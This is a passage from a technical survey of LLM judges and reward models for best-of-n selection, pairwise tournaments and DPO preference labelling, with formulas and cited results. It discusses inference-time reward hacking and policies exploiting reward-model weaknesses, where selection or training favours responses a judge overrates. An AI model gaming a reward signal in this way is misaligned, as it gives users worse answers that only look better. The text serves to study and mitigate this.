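These counts understate how much work comparison takes. The judge reads two responses in each match, and many judges favor one position in the prompt, so a careful developer runs every match twice with the order reversed. A knockout then requires reading about four times as much response text as scoring each response separately. It also takes longer, because each round has to wait for the previous one.

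Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested whether the benefits of knockouts outweigh this drawback. Five verifiers, all prompted versions of one small model, decide each match by vote. Each verifier compares the two solutions in one respect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The order of presentation had a large effect. GPT-5-mini chose the solution shown first in only 32% to 36% of comparisons between GPT-5.2's solutions. Guan and Du therefore count a preference only if it stays the same when the order is reversed, and otherwise assign it at random.

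With eight candidate solutions by GPT-5.2 to each problem from a mathematics competition (AIME), the methods gave these results:

| Method of selection | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Knockout, five verifiers with different criteria | 82.7% |
| Separate approval or rejection by the same five verifiers | 78.0% |
| Knockout, five votes on which solution is better overall | 69.3% |
| Reward model | 68.0% |

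Comparison helped when the verifiers had specific criteria. Without them, it did worse than separate approvals, as it also did in nine of the ten model-task combinations on which Guan and Du ran both methods. This may partly explain Landesberg's mixed results, since the pairwise judge there was prompted for one overall verdict.

In a knockout, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. When a correct solution met an incorrect one, the verifiers chose the correct one 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the task and model. If only one of eight solutions is correct, it has to win three matches in a row, which would happen in 48% to 79% of tournaments at those rates. There were often several correct solutions, though, and redrawing the bracket changed the results little. Letting each candidate lose twice before elimination raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.3% on one chess task with GPT-5.2,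 but lowered the average quality of the chosen moves on another.

On hard problems, the main limit was often the pool of candidates. GPT-5.2 wrote 16 solutions to each problem from a harder mathematics competition (HMMT), and for 57.0% of the problems none of them was correct. For only 1.1% of the problems, the pool had a correct solution but the tournament picked an incorrect one.

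## Best-of-n with larger pools: errors among the highest scores

When no candidate is correct, drawing more makes it more likely that the pool contains a good response, but also more likely that it contains a bad one that the judge greatly overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. If the judge greatly overrates one response in a hundred, about half of all pools of 64 will contain at least one such response, which can then be selected over better ones.

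### Where the winner comes from

A response's score quantile, u, is the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If no two responses tie, a random response is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates has a quantile below u only if all n of them do, which has probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative of this, $n u^{n-1}$. If Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at quantile u, then the average true quality of the winner is

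$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Gui and colleagues base their analysis on this identity, an approach they credit to Khalaf and colleagues. As n grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates in a smaller part of the range.

| n | Median quantile of the winner | Share of winners from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.958 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.989 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.997 | 92% |

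Suppose that every answer is right or wrong, and that the share of right answers rises steadily from 0% at the lowest score to 100% at the highest, so that Q(u) = u. Best-of-64 then gives a right answer 98% of the time. Now suppose that the answers in the top 1% are all wrong instead. The judge's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer falls only from 83% to 81%, but the accuracy of best-of-64 falls to 51%. The best n is now 9 or 10, with an accuracy of 81%, and best-of-256 is right only 8% of the time.

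### When more candidates make the result worse

An extra candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than the current winner. The probability that the winner among n candidates lies below quantile u and the extra candidate lies above it is $u^n(1-u)$, which is largest at u = n/(n+1). For n = 64, this is about the 98.5th percentile, so the effect of a 65th candidate depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around that point.

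Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. If Q drops to zero at the 99th percentile and recovers in the top 0.01%, V(n) rises, falls and then rises again. This contradicts the stronger claim by Khalaf and colleagues that V(n) turns at most once for any bounded measure of true quality. Because V(n) can rise again after falling, stopping at the first decline is sure to find the best n only when Q has a single peak.

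A test on a small pool can't rule out a decline with larger pools either. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores has almost no effect until n approaches 1,000, so a test with 32 candidates per prompt provides little information about it.

### How the judge's errors determine the limit

To find out why Q starts to fall, Gui and colleagues model the judge's score as true quality plus a random error, with true quality limited to a fixed range. A very high score can then come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with an even larger one. Whether Q falls depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

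The table shows this model's results when half of the answers are correct, correct answers have quality 1 and incorrect ones 0, and the errors have a scale of 1. Each percentage is the chance that an answer with the given score is correct.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Effect of raising n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal) | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% | Steady gain |
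| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | Gain, then a plateau |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% | Gain, then a return to the average |

Gaussian errors become rare so quickly as they grow that only a good answer can plausibly explain an extreme score. With Laplace errors, each one-point increase in the error makes it rarer by the same factor, so above a certain point, a higher score adds no information about the answer. Student's t errors have heavy tails, so huge errors are fairly common. An error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9, so an extreme score provides almost no information about the answer.

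A better judge delays the decline in quality under heavy tails but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with very heavy tails, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. The best n rose from 12 to 32, and the drop in quality from the best n to n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

All of this assumes that errors are equally large on good and bad answers. If they are largest on the worst answers, best-of-n can do worse than random choice, even with Gaussian errors, because a very high score most likely belongs to a bad answer with a very large error. Gui and colleagues simulated six judges of this kind, and four of them, including one with a rank accuracy of 83%, showed a clear decline by n = 512.

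### Correct answers against incorrect ones

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion by splitting the candidates into correct and incorrect answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones. Going from one candidate to two helps if a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one, but at large n the outcome depends on which group has more extreme high scores.

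If both groups have Gaussian scores, the group with the wider spread eventually wins, whatever the averages.

| | Correct answers have the wider spread | Incorrect answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Steady improvement | Improvement, then decline |
| Incorrect answers score higher on average | Decline, then improvement | Steady decline |

For the case of improvement followed by decline, Yano and colleagues estimate when the incorrect answers catch up:

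$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^2$$

Here d is how much higher correct answers score than incorrect ones on average, and s is how much larger the standard deviation of scores is for incorrect answers than for correct ones. The value of n* is very sensitive to s. When d = 1, n* is about 7 for s = 0.5 and about 3,000 for s = 0.25.

### How often quality falls in practice

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on public collections with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. With one of these reward models, Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, best-of-32 was 8 to 17 points worse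 than a single random response. The incorrect programs with top scores tended to be longer and more polished than other incorrect programs. For example, they were more often valid Python and more often had a written description of the function.

These six reward models were also poor at ranking programs in general. None had a rank accuracy above 54% on the task, and four were below 50%. That may be why the average quality of the top-scoring responses was not clearly better than rank accuracy at predicting where a lower n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, average quality scored 0.983 and rank accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error.

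The risk of errors among the highest-scoring responses also depends on the model that wrote them. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the ones Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the ones it scored highest were 13 points less accurate than average.

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on much larger pools of 10,000 responses per problem. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset for which they list statistics, but incorrect answers' scores had the larger variance in 16 of them. About 71% of individual cases met both conditions for an eventual decline in accuracy.

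Even so, accuracy over all problems kept rising up to n = 8,192. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, it rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39%. On the subset of problems where accuracy declined at large n, it fell from 16% to 5%. This shows that a rising average can hide declines, but not how common they are, because the subset contains only problems with a decline. The 71% figure doesn't measure their frequency either, since it applies only as n grows without limit, and n* may be larger than any pool a developer would use. Real scores also often depart from the Gaussian shape that the formula assumes.

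### A judge that only says right or wrong

A binary judge shows why false positives matter most at large n. Suppose 30% of the policy's answers are correct, and the judge approves 10% of the incorrect answers (its false positive rate) and rejects 20% of the correct ones (its false negative rate). Then 24% of all answers are correct and approved, and 7% are incorrect and approved. Once the pool is large enough to contain an approved answer almost every time, best-of-n is effectively a random choice among the approved answers, so its accuracy approaches 0.24/0.31, or about 77%. Accuracy is already 74% at n = 8, so larger pools improve it very little.

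| Judge | Accuracy at large n |
|---|---|
| False positive rate 10%, false negative rate 20% | 77% |
| Half the false positives | 87% |
| Half the false negatives | 79% |
| No false negatives | 81% |
| No false positives | 100% |

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) proves the general result for each kind of error on its own. False positives alone put a ceiling on accuracy, while false negatives alone only slow its approach to 100%. When both occur, as in the example, false negatives also lower the ceiling slightly, because fewer correct answers score as high as the false positives.

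The ceiling is also lower on harder problems. If only 5% of the policy's answers are correct, the same judge's ceiling is 0.04/0.135, or about 30%. Selecting from extra candidates is least reliable on hard problems, where developers most want it.

### How far selection moves the policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much selection changes a policy. It is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. If ties and repeated responses are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm gives

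$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 8.01 for n = 8,192. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In their simplest counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is accurate when each response is so unlikely that the pool almost never contains it twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

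With the binary judge above, the divergence levels off at log(1/0.31), or about 1.17, because approved answers become at most 1/0.31 times as likely.

The bound on the divergence depends only on n, so it is the same for a perfect judge as for one whose highest-scoring 1% of answers are all wrong. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee that the selected answers are good.

### Capping n

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n. For each reward model and task, Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to look for a bad top and choose a cap on n, and the other half to measure the effect. Compared with best-of-32, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six failing combinations and by 0.9 points on average over all 65. This method requires a set of responses whose correctness is known, as does HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues that looks for the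 n at which true quality peaks.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no such labels. As scores come in, it fits two Gaussian curves to them and assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. If the curve for incorrect answers is wider, sampling stops once n passes the estimated n*, though never before 32 candidates.

With the reward model from RewardBench 2 and a limit of 8,192 candidates, the rule saved 32% of the computation and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems with a decline, it recovered only part of the loss, raising accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%, compared with 19.0% for best-of-32. Capping every problem at 32 candidates would have given a lower overall accuracy of 31.5%.

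### Softer and more cautious selection

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where r is the candidate's score. With λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and with a very large λ the method is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n. The probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so margins and scale matter again.

Gui and colleagues avoided this dependence by using quantiles instead of scores. Their soft selection gained 9.2 points on the six failing combinations, as much as the caps did. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found only a modest benefit with 75 candidates. No single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error.

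Pessimistic methods instead give less weight to high scores on unusual responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) limit how much selection can raise any response's probability above its original value, and prove that quality then does not decline as n grows. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the accuracy of their method did not fall.

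In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this approach is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including good ones. They subtract a separate penalty from each response's score. To calculate it, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those on which the reward model is reliable.

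The network was trained only on GSM8K and tested on GSM8K, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell in the table gives the peak accuracy over all n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
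| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. But on the other two sets, choosing the most typical response worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. Because adding the score made selection worse there, these results are weak evidence of how much the penalty would help a judge that ranks well.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate how heavy the upper tail of the scores is for each prompt and select a response more cautiously when it is heavier. They report that this works better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

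But Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail is harmless if the extreme scores belong to correct answers. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting failures, scoring 0.355 on the scale where chance is 0.5. They lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself. To tell whether the extreme scores belong to correct answers, a developer needs either some responses of known quality or an assumption like the one in Yano and colleagues' stopping rule.

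## Preference labels for DPO: which response wins

A judge's mistake in best-of-n affects one answer, but in DPO it enters the training set, and the policy may carry it over to other prompts. DPO also needs a rejected response, so the judge's errors in ranking the worst responses matter too.

### From scores to a loss

In the usual pipeline, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, the developer picks one as chosen and another as rejected, and DPO trains the policy on the pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on language models developed in Japan, describes one example. For most prompts, the judge rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. When several responses tied for the lowest score, the developers randomly selected up to two of them. For safety prompts,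 they also required the chosen response to score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. To limit length bias, they excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

The DPO loss for a pair, given earlier, is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Here $m = \beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ is the policy's own margin between the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, and $h$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier a response has become than under the reference policy. The gradient of the loss is

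$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−m) is the weight on each pair's push. The policy usually starts out identical to the reference, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls to 0.27 when m reaches 1 and to 0.05 when m reaches 3.

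The judge's scores don't enter the gradient either, so with hard labels the judge affects training only by determining which two responses form the pair and which one wins.

### What a flipped label does

If the judge prefers the wrong response in a pair, the bracketed term changes sign. At the start of training, the update from a flipped label exactly cancels the update from a correct label on the same pair. If the judge flips a random 20% of labels, the average first update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size.

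Flipped labels get more weight later in training. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to prefer the better of two responses by a margin of 2. A correct label on this pair would now have a weight of 0.12, but a flipped one would have 0.88, because the loss gives a judge's error the same weight as a pair that the policy hasn't learned yet.

Random flips are still fairly harmless as long as most labels on similar pairs are right. If the same pair came up many times with 20% of its labels flipped, the loss would be lowest at m = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the probability of the better response relative to the worse one would by then have grown by a factor of about a million. Systematic errors are more harmful because they can make most labels wrong on some kinds of question. This happens if a judge favors long answers on questions where the long answers are usually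 worse. The loss is then lowest at a negative m, so the policy learns to favor the worse answers too.

Offline training cannot correct this, because the judge labels every pair before the first update and never labels the updated policy's responses. Iterative versions of DPO may correct it, because the judge labels new responses in each round. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds, each with new prompts and new responses from the current policy. But its method also replays some pairs from earlier rounds, including any flipped ones, and a judge with a consistent bias would make the same mistake on the new responses.

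The policy being trained can also provide some evidence about whether a label is right. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's m with a running average over recent pairs. A value well above the average counts in favor of the label, and a value well below it counts in favor of reversing the label. For values near the average, the method gives more weight to treating the pair as a tie. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, policies trained this way won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. However, the method can only catch errors that conflict with what the policy has learned from the other labels, so it would miss a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

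Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide evidence on how much label noise DPO tolerates. They trained an 8B model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer a 3B model's responses over a 1.5B model's, without using a judge. When they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, it chose the 3B model's response in 80.5% of them. The trained model's average score over 11 benchmarks was 63.4 with the original labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. Changing about a fifth of the labels hardly affected the result, perhaps because many of the disputed pairs were close in quality.

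Reversing all the labels, however, can push the model in the opposite direction. In a test with an artificial goal, Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. After training to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it averaged 81.1, but with the labels reversed it averaged 1.1.

A result on mathematics seems to contradict this. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on pairs of solutions in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Some of the gain may also come from DPO training on such pairs regardless of which solution is chosen. An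 improvement over the model before DPO is therefore weak evidence that the judge labelled the pairs correctly.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the first reward-model benchmark explicitly tied to how people rate the policies after training. The benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses by 20 models with a set of responses known to be correct or incorrect. They then checked which of its measures predict the result of training.

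Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all of them. For each reward model, the chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank, with the same draw used for all nine. DPO then produced nine policies that differed only because of the labels. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes between these policies and three unmodified Llama models.

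The table shows the resulting Arena scores alongside two measures that LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists for the hard prompts in PPE. Accuracy is the share of human votes that the reward model matches. Rank correlation measures how closely the reward model's ranking of the 20 models agrees with the human ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score after DPO |
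|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without DPO. Training it on labels from four of the nine reward models lowered that score slightly, by less than the margin of error. With the 44-point gap between the top and bottom of the table, the top model would win about 56% of votes against the bottom one.

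Frick and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the Arena score, with a correlation of 0.77. Rank correlations over whole models predicted almost nothing. Of the reward models in the table, Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the 20 models best but had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, and the policy trained with it finished near the bottom. A ranking of models averages over thousands of judgments, so errors on individual pairs can cancel, whereas DPO uses every judgment as a label. The gap Landesberg reports between global and within-prompt correlation has a similar cause.

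The kind of pair also matters. Accuracy on RewardBench, the main benchmark for reward models at the time, correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

Frick and colleagues also asked how to combine a reward model's results on different categories of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and instruction following. The weaker categories predicted the outcome better than the average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. That fits online reinforcement learning better than offline DPO, where the policy can't search for responses that the judge overrates. A simpler explanation is that a category with mostly wrong labels trains the policy in the wrong direction, and good labels in other categories don't correct the error.

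Nine reward models are a small sample. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 among nine cases runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, so the highest correlations are probably somewhat too high. They used one base model and one recipe for building preference pairs. The rejected response in that recipe has a random rank, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy at the bottom of the pool.

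### Best against worst, or best against random

Judge B in the earlier example scored the best of four answers highest but the second-best, which has quality 0.6, lowest. Pairing best against worst therefore always rejects the second-best answer. Pairing best against random rejects it in only a third of the pairs, and the average quality of the rejected answers drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one usually produces fewer flipped labels, because the margin between their scores is wide. Suppose scores and quality are normally distributed within each prompt, with a correlation of 0.5. The judge then orders 66% of pairs correctly when the scores are one standard deviation apart, 79% when they are two apart and 95% when they are four apart. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, even an extreme margin may not make the label this reliable.

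| Recipe | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | The top and the bottom of the pool |
| Best against random | Mainly the top |
| Best of many against worst of five | The extreme top, and roughly the lower part |
| Only pairs above a minimum margin | The order, and the size of margins across prompts |
| Stronger model's response against weaker model's | Nothing, since no judge is involved |

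*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Khaki and colleagues in which the first two recipes performed similarly on several tasks.

Pairing the best response with the worst has a weakness that shows in larger pools, where the rejected responses come from the extreme low end of the policy's range of scores. Half of them come from the lowest 13% with five responses per prompt, and from the lowest 0.35% with 200. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the pool from 5 to 200 for four models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. None of the four improved steadily, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got clearly worse.

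To find out why, they picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then trained each model separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. The rejected response that worked best was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the one with the minimum score. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned from pairs at two standard deviations above and below the mean, its length-corrected win rate was 48.2%, about three points higher than when it learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairs with very small gaps in score gave poor results. The win rate was only 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean and the chosen response was two above.

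Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. The cause could also be judge errors among the lowest-scored responses, or rejected responses so broken that the policy has little to learn from them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

They instead choose the best response from the whole pool and reject the worst of a random five. With 400 responses per prompt, this gave 49.1%, against 42.0% for pairing the best with the worst of the whole pool. They use the worst of five to approximate the point two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it is only about 1.2 standard deviations below on average. The results are therefore better evidence for avoiding the very lowest-scoring responses than for rejecting a response at any exact point in the distribution.

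### The quality of the chosen response against the gap

A better chosen response usually also means a wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so experiments have to vary the two separately. Pan and colleagues sorted responses into five tiers with a reward model and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. When the worst response was always rejected, moving the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, moving the rejected response from the second-best tier to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

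In a further test, improving the chosen responses while keeping a similar gap between chosen and rejected responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Pan and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then

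$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Where chosen responses are rare, this ratio is small anyway, so it matters little which bad responses the developer rejects there. On this account, the judge's precision at the top matters most.

Geng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model. Training it to prefer a 3B model's responses over a 1.5B model's gave an average score of 63.4, against 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen responses came from much stronger models. They then paired seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, in all 21 combinations. Results improved as the average gap in quality grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen responses made little difference once they were about as good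 as those of the model in training. Training to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 14B or 32B model hurt performance. In those runs, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, which the DPO loss allows because it depends only on the difference between them.

The two studies may cover different parts of the same curve. Some of the chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' lower tiers come from older models and may be worse than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters below that level. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' pairs may all be wide enough to lie on the plateau. This is hard to check because the studies measured quality on different scales.

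*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that neither account would lead one to expect. In experiments on programming tasks, the researchers kept the chosen solutions fixed and varied only the source of the rejected ones. The trained model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as they replaced a 14B model's own failed solutions with failures by a 1B model. Every rejected program had failed at least one test, so the labels were correct in both sets, and a judge of correctness would not have favored either set. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to near misses. A program that is almost right shares most of its features with the chosen one, so the two terms in the gradient's bracket largely cancel. Using meaningless text of the same length as the rejected response was little better than using no rejected response.

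*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) addresses the dispute between strong and fine contrasts by deriving an ideal distribution for the rejected responses. If the chosen responses come from the reference policy and the target policy is $\pi^*$, the formula above requires

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

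With β = 0.1, a response that should become 100 times more likely would appear only 37% less often among the rejected responses than one whose probability should stay the same. This contrast is much weaker than pairing the best response with the worst. But the result assumes a known target and chosen responses that nobody has selected for quality, so it isn't a recipe for ordinary pipelines.

### Discarding pairs with small margins

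Many developers drop pairs whose scores are too close. The method that Tsai and colleagues tested does this on theoretical grounds, because a hard label treats the preference as certain, which is closer to the truth when the margin is wide. The exact threshold made little difference in their runs, where raising the minimum margin from 1 to 5 changed the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by at most 2.4 points. The win rate fell by 6 to 10 points when they kept only the pairs in which a stronger teacher model's response beat the policy's own, so the pairs that the policy had won were useful. These were single runs, and GPT-4o was both the labeler and the final judge.

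Lee and colleagues selected preference pairs for DPO by the gap between a judge's ratings of the reasoning in the two responses. On hard mathematics problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps gave an accuracy within 0.65 percentage points of the 60% reached with all 16,500 pairs. Selection was most reliable when it used gaps in how well each step followed from the last.

Unlike picking the best and worst response, applying a threshold to margins requires a margin of 1 to mean about the same on every prompt. Otherwise, the threshold will favor prompts on which the judge happens to spread its scores widely. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* requires the top score to exceed 3 for safety prompts, a rule that also depends on the level of the scores, as a filter does.

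## Judge confidence as a soft preference label

A developer who drops pairs with small margins uses the judge's confidence only to decide which pairs to keep. Every remaining pair gets a hard label, however confident the judge was. With soft labels, the judge's probability p that the first response is better enters the DPO loss directly. It therefore matters whether p is calibrated, meaning that the first response is better in about 70% of the pairs where p is 0.7.

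### The target that a soft label sets

Let m be the policy's own margin between the first and the second response, as in the standard DPO loss. The soft-label loss counts each of the two possible verdicts in proportion to its probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\,p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero when σ(m) = p. The loss is therefore lowest at

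$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the log-odds of the label. Training widens the margin when it is below this target and narrows it when it is above. With a hard label, p = 1 and the derivative is negative at every finite m, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Only the end of training or the pull of other pairs stops it.

If the right label for a pair is 0.70, the target margin is about 0.85. An overconfident judge that gives 0.95 raises the target to 2.94. Since m is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, with β = 0.1 the target for that difference rises from 8.5 to 29.4. The first response's probability relative to the second's would grow about 4,800-fold at the correct target and about 6 trillion-fold at the overconfident one. Training may never get that far, but the pair's gradient will keep increasing the margin after it passes 0.85.

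If the label comes from a reward model through the Bradley–Terry formula, its log-odds are the difference between the two scores. The policy's margin then settles at this difference, which is also the margin under the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β. So soft-label DPO targets the same policy as reinforcement learning with that reward model and depends on the scale of the scores in the same way.

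Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that even with a soft label, the optimum fixes only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. In an example adapted from theirs, the reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, β is 1 and the label is 10/11. The loss is lowest when the first response is 20 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.002 and 0.0001, which make the better response ten times less likely than under the reference policy.

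### Where the probability comes from

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of soft preference labels: the probabilities of the judge's output tokens, repeated votes, a probability the judge states when asked, and a reward model's margin converted to a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) computed soft labels from the judge's token probabilities. Their prompt shows two responses and ends where the judge should name the better one. They took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. In some versions the judge first wrote out its reasoning, which usually raised agreement with human raters. Averaging over several sampled rationales lowered agreement, though it might be expected to recover the uncertainty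 that a single rationale hides.

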